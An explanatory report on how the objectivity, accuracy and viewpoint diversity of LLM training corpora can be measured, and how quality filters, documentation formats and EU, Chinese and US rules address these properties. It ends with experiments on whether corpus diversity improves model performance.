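Quality classifiers don't reliably remove offensive text either. In tests by Stranisci and Hardmeier, two classifiers kept a higher share of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The classifier with Wikipedia as its reference set kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones. The classifier based on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

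Developers who want to exclude falsehoods need a method other than quality classifiers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers used blacklists of web addresses to remove sites linked to propaganda and disinformation. Blacklists have the same drawbacks as other site ratings, but they at least target falsehoods.

The effect on viewpoint diversity is less clear. A filter that removes 90% of a pool and favors some topics and styles could easily remove most of the text for a position that people defend mainly in blogs or forums. In the school newspapers, opinion articles scored about 5 points lower if they contained words such as "I" or "you", so personal arguments may be at a disadvantage. But a filter could make viewpoints more evenly represented if it removed thousands of repetitive pages taking the same side.

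No published study seems to have measured the political leaning of the same pool of text before and after a quality filter. The nearest evidence is again from the school newspapers. When Gururangan and colleagues added the 2016 Republican vote share to their analysis, scores were about 1.1 points lower in a county where that share was 10 percentage points higher. Adding the vote share also made the effects of rural location and home values statistically insignificant, because all three are correlated. The researchers consider wealth and geography more plausible explanations than politics. How a county's adults vote is also a weak measure of the opinions in its students' articles.

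Some reference sets may have a political effect. In 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, so the links they upvoted may lean left. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 points higher than ones about food, which suggests it could raise the share of political text. Neither finding shows whether the filter scores left-leaning and right-leaning articles differently. Ceron and colleagues found that differently curated corpora lean in a similar political direction, but they compared finished corpora, so they could not isolate a filter's effect.

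Researchers could test directly whether a quality filter shifts the political balance of a corpus, without training a new model. They could label a random sample of the pool as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, run the filter on it, and count the labels among the documents it keeps. Suppose that 4% of the pool is left-leaning and 2% right-leaning, and that the filter keeps 12% of the left-leaning documents, 8% of the right-leaning ones and 10% of the pool as a whole. Political text would grow only from 6% to 6.4% of the corpus, but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 2 to 3. If the two rates were swapped, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33.

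In the first case, a sample of 200,000 documents would leave about 960 left-leaning and 320 right-leaning ones after filtering. If the labels are correct, that is enough to estimate that the new ratio is between about 2.6 and 3.4. People would have to check some labels before and after filtering, because the labeling software might produce more false positives on the kinds of pages that the filter keeps.

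## What do data documentation standards record?

Testing how a filter changes the political mix of a corpus requires the text from before and after filtering. Outsiders rarely have either, so they rely on documentation, a written account of the data by the people who made it. Researchers and industry groups have proposed standard formats for these accounts, and since August 2025 the European Union has required one for new general-purpose AI models. Most of the fields are for describing where the data came from, and hardly any are for measurements of its contents.

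### Formats from researchers and industry

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018, modeled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. The makers of a dataset answer dozens of questions about its purpose, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Data Statements*, also proposed in 2018, were designed by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman for language data. They focus on who produced the text, who labeled it, the setting it came from and the variety of language it uses.

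In 2022, researchers at Google introduced *Data Cards*, which document a dataset in layers. The first layer gives basic facts such as the dataset's size, and the deepest explains why its creators made particular choices.

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes a dataset in labeled fields that a program can use to find and load it. An extension for responsible AI adds fields on data collection, annotators, known biases and limitations. The bias field mostly contains free text, so a program could collect the entries from many datasets but couldn't average or rank them.

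The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audits existing datasets instead of giving their makers a form to fill out. In 2023 it traced the sources, creators and licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets, most of them for post-training. License information on popular hosting sites was missing for over 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. A later audit examined whether about 14,000 web domains in three large corpora allowed AI crawlers.

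| Property | Closest fields | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Known errors and noise (Datasheets); how the makers validated the data (Datasheets, Data Cards) | Prose |
| Source reliability | Collection process (Datasheets, Croissant); original sources (Data Provenance Initiative) | Prose, or a list of sources without ratings |
| Neutrality | Known biases (Croissant); reasons for choosing the texts (Data Statements) | Prose |
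| Viewpoint diversity | Shares of groups such as age or gender (Datasheets); backgrounds of authors and annotators (Data Statements) | Prose, with some counts of people |

None of these formats has a field for the share of claims that are false, the share of text from reliable publishers or the number of positions on a dispute. Datasheets mention political opinions only in a list of sensitive personal information, where the concern is privacy.

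Data Statements come closest to recording viewpoint diversity because they describe the people who produced the text, and people of different ages, regions and classes may hold different views. These traits are only loosely connected to views, though, and describing everyone is practical for 50 recorded interviews but not for billions of web pages by unknown people.

### Counting what a corpus contains

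Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's in My Big Data?* that developers typically describe how they made the largest text datasets but don't document what the datasets contain. The team built tools to examine dataset contents and ran 16 analyses on ten open corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama.

The tools count and search. To count, many processors each go through part of the corpus and then combine their results into exact totals, such as the number of documents from each web domain.

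Exact counting is impractical when there are too many different items to hold in memory, such as all the ten-word sequences in a corpus. The software then converts each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. Two sequences occasionally get the same code, which inflates the count, but a larger table of codes makes this rarer.

Before any search, the software builds an index that lists the documents in which each word appears, like the index of a book. A researcher can then look up a phrase and get the documents that contain it, along with a count.

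The counts showed large differences between corpora that would have similar descriptions. C4 and mC4-en are both filtered English text from Common Crawl. The New York Times supplied the most pages in C4, at less than 0.05% of the total, while google.com supplied the most in mC4-en, at over 5%. The top source also depended on the unit counted, since Google's patent site supplied the most tokens in C4.

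Elazar and colleagues also found a lot of text that no one would have mentioned in a description of the datasets. Ten question marks in a row appeared 9 million times in C4. The Pile contained 7,533 documents made up only of spaces and similar characters. About half the documents in RedPajama and more than 60% of those in The Pile were duplicates.

The Pile contains duplicates because its makers deliberately repeated some parts. An audit needs both a count of the duplicates and a description of this choice, so that readers know how much repetition resulted and don't mistake it for carelessness.

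The analyses cover toxic language, personal information and leaked benchmark questions, but not the truth of claims or the range of opinions. The closest analysis to either counts how often mentions of demographic groups occur alongside positive or negative language. A phrase search can find every document that mentions a rent cap, but it can't show which side each document takes. The earlier studies of Supreme Court cases and medical claims needed a language model to make that judgment after the search.

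### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and has three sections:

1. General information: the provider, the model, the kinds of data, a size range for each kind, the date of the latest data and the languages.
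2. Sources: public datasets, private datasets, text scraped from the web, user data, machine-generated data and anything else.
3. Processing: how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

One stated aim is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. But the relevant fields are filled in with prose descriptions of languages, regions and types of content, and some of these details are required only where the information is readily available. The size ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The Dolma 3 mix, with 5.93 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range as a corpus 5,000 times smaller.

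To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of their sources. Providers must describe in general terms how they selected parts of large public datasets, but the section on illegal content explicitly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable. A developer could use a quality classifier to drop 90% of its scraped text and write only that it had filtered for quality.

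The most specific requirement is that providers list the top 10% of the web domains from which they scraped text, ranked by the size of the content. Small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A large company that scraped 33.1 million domains, the number in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, would have to list 3.3 million of them, while a small firm that scraped the same number would have to list 1,000.

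The rule is also vague about how to rank the domains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, noted that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all types together, and how to measure size. If all domains were ranked together by bytes, a video site could easily rank above every newspaper.

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might extend this grace period by presenting new models as updates to old ones. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

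### What outsiders could calculate from a domain list

Because the template doesn't require the amount of text from each site, a list of names is enough to count the sources but not to measure how concentrated the text is among them. The list could be the same whether one site supplied nearly all the text or every site supplied an equal amount.

If providers also gave each listed site's share of the text, outsiders could calculate the concentration quite precisely, even though 90% of the sites would be missing from the list. Suppose that a developer scraped 60,100 sites and lists the top 6,010. Ten of them supply 2% of the text each, and the other 6,000 supply 0.01% each, so the listed sites supply 80% altogether. The inverse Simpson index is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. The listed sites contribute

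$$10 \times 0.02^2 + 6{,}000 \times 0.0001^2 = 0.00406$$

to that sum. No unlisted site can have a larger share than the smallest listed one, $m = 0.0001$, and together they have $u = 0.2$ of the text, so

$$\sum_{\text{unlisted}} p_i^2 \le m \sum_{\text{unlisted}} p_i = mu = 0.00002$$

The sum is therefore between 0.00406 and 0.00408, and the effective number of sources is between 245 and 246.3. The order-1 score would be much less certain because it gives small sites more weight. If the unlisted text were spread evenly over all 54,090 unlisted sites, the score could be almost twice what it would be if about 2,000 of them supplied nearly all of that text.

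Outsiders could also look up the listed sites in databases of ratings and report how many have high or low scores, but few of the sites would have ratings. The combined set of expert ratings covers 11,520 sites, which would make up about 0.35% of a list of 3.3 million names even if all of them were on it. Nobody could calculate the rated sites' share of the text from names alone.

The template ranks sites by how much content was scraped from them, which can differ from how much was used in training. If a quality filter keeps half of one site's pages and a twentieth of another's, the site higher on the list may have supplied less of the corpus.

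A domain list isn't enough to measure the stances or accuracy of the text in a corpus. A newspaper's name doesn't show whether the corpus contains its editorials for a rent cap, readers' letters against it, or only football reports. Someone could download pages from the listed sites and check their claims, but those may not be the pages in the corpus.

The list also has a large gap because it covers only text that the provider scraped or had someone else scrape on its behalf. Public datasets such as Common Crawl belong in a different part of the form, so a developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would have no domains to list. Outsiders could download the same archives and count the domains themselves, but only if the developer said which archives it had used.

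### How completely developers fill in the forms

Voluntary documentation is often missing. On Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, the usual form of documentation is a model card. Only 44.2% of models there had one, according to a study cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

In January 2026, Blankvoort and Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and Gahntz of Mozilla searched for summaries that followed the EU template and found four. They also graded a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that had a similar structure, although Microsoft had not labeled it as the required summary. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

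The team divided the template into seven parts, added an eighth for the document as a whole, and wrote 242 small checks, such as whether the provider's name was included.

1. One evaluator gave each test 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient. Important tests had more weight, and tests that didn't apply to a model were left out.
2. A second evaluator went through the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but since they didn't score the documents independently, this is weak evidence of repeatability.
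3. The team averaged the scores into two grades. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
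| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The four labeled summaries had fairly small gaps. SmolLM3's lacked a field on machine-generated data, Bielik's referred readers to other papers for its public datasets, and Bria's gave no contact details for the company itself. The Phi-4 file had no section on user data, and its answer to a question about whether public data had gone into the model was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information.

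A developer can get a high grade by filling in the form well, even if the completed form reveals little about the corpus. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than a yes and the type of content. SmolLM3 and Apertus scored 100% for transparency about scraped data, but most of the section on scraped data apparently didn't apply to them.

Larger developers published summaries around the start of enforcement, but with less detail. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawls. Most said they had used Common Crawl but didn't specify the version, so outsiders couldn't reconstruct the list of sites.

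The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, three months after the model's release in the EU, although summaries are due by the release date. In the field for domain names, OpenAI listed categories such as technical repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". It named Common Crawl but didn't say which version. It described the text as having strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of the EU's languages, and said the corpus is meant to cover a broad range of topics and regions. The summary gives no figures for these claims, and readers can't tell from it whether the corpus includes any newspapers.

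The AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them in *GPAI Training Transparency*, a table it keeps updating. Another 46 models still had no summary. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 C and D+. The top grades all went to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, so a lack of staff or money does not explain the vague summaries well.

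The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that had not published the form.

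### The case for secrecy

Developers' main argument against disclosure is that the contents of a corpus are a trade secret. They spend a lot of money finding good sources and working out how much of each to use, and a competitor could copy the result for free. xAI, the developer of Grok, has made this argument in court against a California disclosure law, which it also says unconstitutionally compels speech. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, reports that a federal court rejected the challenge in March and that xAI is appealing.

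Orr also gives a less public reason for secrecy, which is that disclosing training data increases a developer's risk of copyright lawsuits. A list of scraped sites could identify potential plaintiffs. This gives companies a motive for secrecy but doesn't justify it to the public, since the EU template exists partly to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* disputes that developers have much to protect. It suggests they may be reluctant to admit that they all start from essentially the same public data. If they do, a competitor would learn little from a list of domains.

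This is plausible for the raw web text, but developers differ a lot in what they do with that text. The Dolma 3 team trained many small models to choose its data proportions, and a rival could avoid that expense by copying the proportions. The trade-secret argument is therefore stronger for proportions and filters than for names of websites. However, proportions are also the information an outsider would most need to measure balance.

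Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing measurements instead of lists. A big company could afford to do this, since Elazar and colleagues ran their counts on a single large computer. It could report the effective number of its sources, the share of text from sites with high and low ratings, and the left and right shares of its political text, along with the error rate of the labels. None of these figures would identify a site. However, outsiders would have to trust them unless an independent auditor could repeat the counts on the corpus. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the template doesn't include measurements like these.

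Orr doubts that more detail about contents would be enough, because it wouldn't reveal why developers made their choices. Documentation tends to present improvised decisions as a tidy story, and outsiders don't know how the big developers' crawlers select pages. The reasons don't affect measurements of balance, since a corpus with 90% of its text on one side has that split whether or not anyone intended it, but they matter for judging whether a developer chose its text by rules that both sides could accept.

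## What do laws require, and how do they turn the words into tests?

The EU's template requires developers to describe their data, but it sets no standard for how objective or diverse the data must be. By contrast, Article 7(4) of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires providers to take effective measures to "increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity of training data". The Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

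### From ensuring to increasing

The April 2023 draft demanded much more. Providers had to "ensure" all four qualities, in the English translation by DigiChina, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). In DigiChina's forum of specialists, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, one contributor called this clause striking and thought it might force Chinese companies to build much better filters. The draft also required a model's output to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to stop a model from repeating a prohibited answer.

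The final version dropped the deadline and requires only an increase in the four qualities. *Full steam ahead* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the change as a shift from prescribing outcomes to setting a standard for the process.

The two versions would need different measurements. To enforce the draft, a regulator would have needed an absolute limit, such as the highest acceptable share of false claims, and a literal reading of "ensure" would have set that limit at zero. To show an increase, a developer need only compare the corpus before and after a change. Cutting the share of false claims from 2% to 1.9% would increase accuracy, although people would have to check about 147,000 claims from each version to get the margin of error down to the size of the improvement. The Measures specify no starting point, minimum improvement or method, so almost any cleanup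 could qualify.

Regulators can learn more about training data than the public can. Under the Interim Measures, providers must explain the sources and types of their training data to inspectors on request. Where no other law sets a penalty for a violation, authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### The four words in the national standards

Two national standards from the Standardization Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025, give providers more detail. GB/T 45652, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers training data. GB/T 45654, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers generative AI services as a whole, including their data. GB/T standards are recommended rather than compulsory, but GB/T 45654 supports the government's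 filing and registration of AI services, so providers have good reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that translated GB/T 45654, doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

| Word in Article 7(4) | What the standards require | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | An assessment of the data's truthfulness | The provider carried one out |
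| Accuracy | Hand checks on samples of labeled data, and new labels for any batch with inaccurate content | None for pretraining text |
| Objectivity | Labeling rules that guide annotators toward objective data | None |
| Diversity | Several sources for each language and type of data | At least two sources, each with at least 1% |

GB/T 45652 requires the truthfulness assessment but includes no method for it. An evaluator checks design documents, logs and equipment for evidence that the provider made an assessment. The result doesn't affect compliance, so a provider that found 30% of the claims in its corpus were false would pass this item, as would one that found 1%. It is also unclear which property the provider should assess, because the Chinese term, *zhenshixing*, can mean that a statement is true or that a record is authentic, and an authentic newspaper page can contain a false report.

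The rules for post-training data go a little further and require providers to check the data for factual errors. Providers that train on AI-written text also need a procedure for finding false statements in it. Evaluators again look for records of these checks, and the standard sets no limit on the share of errors.

GB/T 45654 mentions objectivity in its requirements for the rules given to annotators, the people who label data or write sample answers. Those rules must be good enough to help annotators produce data with "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". These are the same four qualities as in Article 7(4), and the standard doesn't define them either. Ordinary web pages in a pretraining corpus have no annotators, so this requirement doesn't apply to them. GB/T 45652, the standard specifically for training data, doesn't mention objectivity.

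### What the percentages count

The most detailed tests concern what the standards call illegal and "unhealthy" information. An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Violations of "core socialist values" (8 risks). These include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
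- Discrimination (9 risks), for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation.
- Commercial violations (5 risks), such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
- Violations of other people's rights (7 risks), such as defamation and breaches of privacy.
- Failures in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information (2 risks). One is content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, and the other is content that doesn't help the user.

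The definition of illegal and unhealthy information mainly covers the first four groups, which contain 29 risks, so it leaves out the item closest to factual inaccuracy. A false statement can still count under the first group, but only if it is also harmful, so a web page with the wrong opening date for a bridge presumably would not.

Providers apply the list at several points.

1. Before collecting data from a source, they check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, they must not collect from that source.
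2. After collection, they sample again and must not train on any source above 5%.
3. They filter all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers or human checks. The appendix on test methods recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first group, with weekly updates.
4. People check at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must be free of listed risks. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and there the pass mark is 98%.

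The hand check's sample of 4,000 items is large enough to be useful, and at most 160 of them can be bad. If 4% of all items in the corpus are bad, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. A corpus with 3.5% bad items would pass about 96% of the time, one with 4.5% about 7% of the time, and one with 5% almost never. These figures assume that the checkers label every item correctly. But the list doesn't define harm to the national image, so two careful teams could disagree about the same 4,000 items by much more than 0.6 points.

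A different weakness of the software check is that a poor detector makes it easier to pass. Suppose 3% of a corpus is bad. Software that catches half the bad items, with no false alarms, would flag 1.5% of the data, and the corpus would pass. If the software caught 90% instead, it would flag 2.7%, and the corpus would fail. GB/T 45652 sets no minimum accuracy for the software.

Many developers outside China also filter out pornography, ethnic hatred or private information. The political items on the list reduce viewpoint diversity more directly, because they exclude whole positions. If a provider removes every text that calls for an end to the socialist system, the corpus will be one-sided on that question but can still pass every test. The ban on sources can also remove unrelated text. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles fell under one of the listed risks, a provider would have to leave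 out the other 94% too.

### Two sources or millions

The source rule is the only numerical test that deals with diversity. Under GB/T 45652, data of the same type must come from several sources, each supplying at least 1%. Text in one language counts as a type, as do code, images, audio and video.

A corpus with 99% of its English text from one source and 1% from another would pass. Its effective number of sources, at order 1, is about 1.06, and a single source would give 1. The 1% minimum also limits each type of data to 100 sources. A corpus drawn equally from 101 websites would fail because each would supply only about 0.99%, although its effective number is 101. A corpus can therefore fail even if it is about 95 times as diverse in its sources as one that passes.

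If each website counts as a source, any ordinary selection of text from a Common Crawl archive would fail, because it would include far more than 100 sites. Regulators presumably don't read the rule this way, since it would rule out most large web corpora, but the wording allows it. GB/T 45652 doesn't define "source". GB/T 45654 defines it for its own rules, and that definition covers a domain name, a data provider and an open-source training dataset.

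Counting a whole dataset as one source makes the rule much easier to satisfy. A developer could take 99% of its English text from Common Crawl and the rest from a publisher. But this reading could also discourage developers from including small collections. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, for example, make up 0.04% of the Dolma 3 mix. If that mix had to meet the standard and the two together counted as one separate source, the developer would need to drop them or use about 25 times as much of their text. Dropping them would be easier but would make the corpus slightly less diverse.

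The evaluation section of GB/T 45652 suggests a third reading. It requires at least two sources but applies the 1% minimum to "each kind" of source, such as websites, other organizations or users. Under this reading, a corpus drawn from millions of websites could pass if at least 1% of its text came from another kind of source, such as a licensed archive. However, this passage is worded as if it applied only to open-source datasets, so its scope is unclear.

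The effect of the 5% rule also depends on what counts as a source. If each website is a source, the provider has to sample every site and can exclude those that fail. If Common Crawl is a single source, one sample covers the whole archive, and a site made up entirely of prohibited content could pass the source check because the rest of the archive is clean. The later filter would then have to catch it.

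Both standards also require providers who train on foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data. Foreign data includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. Neither standard sets a number for "reasonable", so the rule gives no measure of geographic balance.

The percentage tests measure whether a corpus complies with China's content restrictions, and the source rule measures whether a provider has at least one minor alternative to its main supplier. None of them measures factual accuracy, neutrality or viewpoint diversity, so they have poor content validity for the four words in Article 7(4). This isn't a fault in the standards, whose titles and introductions present them as rules for safety and security. But a provider can't use a pass as evidence that its corpus is objective or diverse.

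### Diversity in the rules on human-like chatbots

China has since used the word again in draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (December 2025) required training datasets to conform to core socialist values and reflect traditional Chinese culture. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* said that turning this into concrete compliance steps is a major challenge.

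According to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), the authorities released the final version of the draft regulations on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The regulations cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as companion chatbots, and exclude work assistants and tools that answer factual questions. The final version's article on training data still refers to core socialist values but no longer mentions traditional culture.

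Providers must also enhance the diversity of their data. The same clause requires them to make output safer through negative sampling, which trains a model on examples of what to avoid, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to make the model fail. Diversity here may therefore mean a wide range of safety examples. A developer could add thousands of different manipulative conversations, each marked as something to avoid, without adding any viewpoints on public disputes. The new rules contain no measure of diversity either.

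These rules supplement the 2023 Measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) contrasts the rules' narrow target with the broader regulation of generative AI, which still applies.

### US rules on model output

US federal policy applies similar words to a model's answers instead of its data. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy:

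- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: a model should be a nonpartisan tool. Developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies should apply the order. It mentions diverse data only in a footnote that repeats the order's definition of a large language model as one trained on "vast, diverse datasets". Diversity is assumed in that definition, but neither principle requires it.

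The memo requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, a user guide, and a way to report bad output. An agency that wants more can ask for the results of bias tests, how training affected the model's factual accuracy, which instructions and filters shape its answers, and whether the developer changed anything to satisfy a foreign government. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights, and does not call for disclosure of the political mix of the corpus.

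The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask a model for the best case for a rent cap, then for the best case against it, and compare the two answers for length, tone and quality. This checks for equal treatment, which is only one standard of balance. Equally confident essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would pass a simple prompt-pair test but violate the truth-seeking principle. The memo gives no pass mark and no method for choosing the questions on which a model should treat both sides alike.

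The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts the memo into the department's contracts through a model clause. The clause bars an AI system from systematically favoring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. This is stricter than the order's restriction on developers, which covers only judgments they build in intentionally. If a model leaned left only because its corpus did, its developer could breach the contract without breaking that restriction.

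The clause also requires contractors to describe the characteristics of the data where they can reasonably know them. They must warn the department before major changes to training sources that are likely to affect accuracy or neutrality, as far as they know about the changes and can disclose them. But the required bias tests examine output. Contractors must repeat them at least once a year unless the department sets another schedule. If they fail to correct a problem, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

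Testing a model's output captures the effects of post-training and doesn't require the vendor to reveal its corpus. However, a model may pass only because of the instructions the vendor places before every conversation, and another agency that replaces those instructions could get different answers. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the corpus is balanced.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo exempts national security systems and expires on 11 December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise. The Energy Department issued its letter on 8 May 2026 and told contracting officers to use the clause immediately. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts.

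### Representative data in the EU

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data requirements only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

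A representative dataset matches the makeup of some population, even if that population isn't very diverse. If 70% of job applicants in a region belong to one group, 25% to another and 5% to a third, the dataset should have the same shares. Equal shares would score higher on diversity but would be less representative. A hiring tool's intended purpose identifies the population to match, but a general corpus serves thousands of purposes, so there is no single population to compare it with.

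"Free of errors" is also easier to apply to a table of applicants than to a web corpus. A wrong date of birth in the table is clearly an error. But if a corpus contains an exact copy of a web page that makes a false claim, it isn't obvious whether the data contains an error. The page might be useful for a model meant to detect false claims. The article sets no maximum error rate for either kind of data.

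It is also unclear how far Article 10 applies to pretraining. A general-purpose language model isn't automatically a high-risk system, but a company might build a hiring tool on one. The company could check its own applicant records, but the model's developer might refuse to let it see the pretraining corpus.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed the Act's high-risk rules shortly before they were due to start. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standardization committee time to write detailed standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law.

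The amendment also added Article 4a (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), which lets providers process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct the biases covered by Article 10. In EU law, sensitive data includes people's political opinions, so a provider could in principle test whether a hiring tool treats applicants differently because of their politics. This would test for discrimination between people, but it wouldn't measure how many political positions the training text contains.

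An existing international standard suggests what more detailed rules might look like. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) has separate sections of measures for accuracy, credibility, balance, diversity and representativeness. European standards bodies adopted it in 2025, but that alone doesn't mean companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the AI Act. According to *ISO 5259*, an online guide, the standard defines diversity as the degree to which the difference between samples is "adequate". A company would still have to decide which differences to measure and how much is enough.

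## Do diversity scores predict how well a model performs?

Whatever the law requires, developers have reason to want diverse training data because they expect it to produce a better model. If they are right, models trained on corpora with higher diversity scores should do better on benchmarks. Experiments so far give this only limited support. A close match between the training text and the test seems to matter more than variety, and variety helps mainly when the test is varied too.

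### What a fair test requires

The easiest check is to rank existing corpora by diversity score and see whether the models trained on them rank in the same order by performance. The Pile, for instance, has a higher Task2Vec coefficient than US patents. A model trained on The Pile would surely answer general questions better, but the two corpora also differ in subject and style, and may differ in how well they are written. Any of these differences could explain the result.

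An intervention study builds corpora that differ in diversity score and keeps everything else the same. Each model has the same number of parameters, $N$, and learns from the same number of tokens, $D$, so training takes the same amount of computation, roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. The researchers compare benchmark results, ideally over several runs with different random starting points.

It is hard to change a corpus's diversity without also changing its subject matter. Adding recipes to a collection of court rulings raises its diversity, but if the benchmark score then rises, the recipes themselves might be the reason. One remedy is to build many corpora at each level of diversity, using different subjects, so that no subject appears only in highly diverse corpora.

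*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) varies the number of topics in artificial training text. Each topic is a random set of word probabilities, and each document contains words drawn from one topic. Models trained on few topics behaved as if they had learned each one, while models trained on many relied on the words that had already appeared in the document. The number of topics alone can therefore change how a model makes predictions, although strings of random words are very different from web pages.

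### Patents, medical abstracts and a mixture

In a 2023 workshop abstract, Miranda and colleagues conjectured that their Task2Vec diversity coefficient could help developers build useful datasets. They later tested this by training 44 models from scratch, ranging from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on patents (diversity coefficient 0.158), abstracts of medical papers (0.168), or an equal mixture of the two (0.195). They kept the number of tokens and the training settings the same within each comparison.

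Miranda and colleagues measured prediction loss on two collections of web text, C4 and OpenWebText2. Loss fell as the diversity coefficient rose, and a straight line explained about 80% of the variation on average. They conclude that diversity "causally leads to improved evaluation performance".

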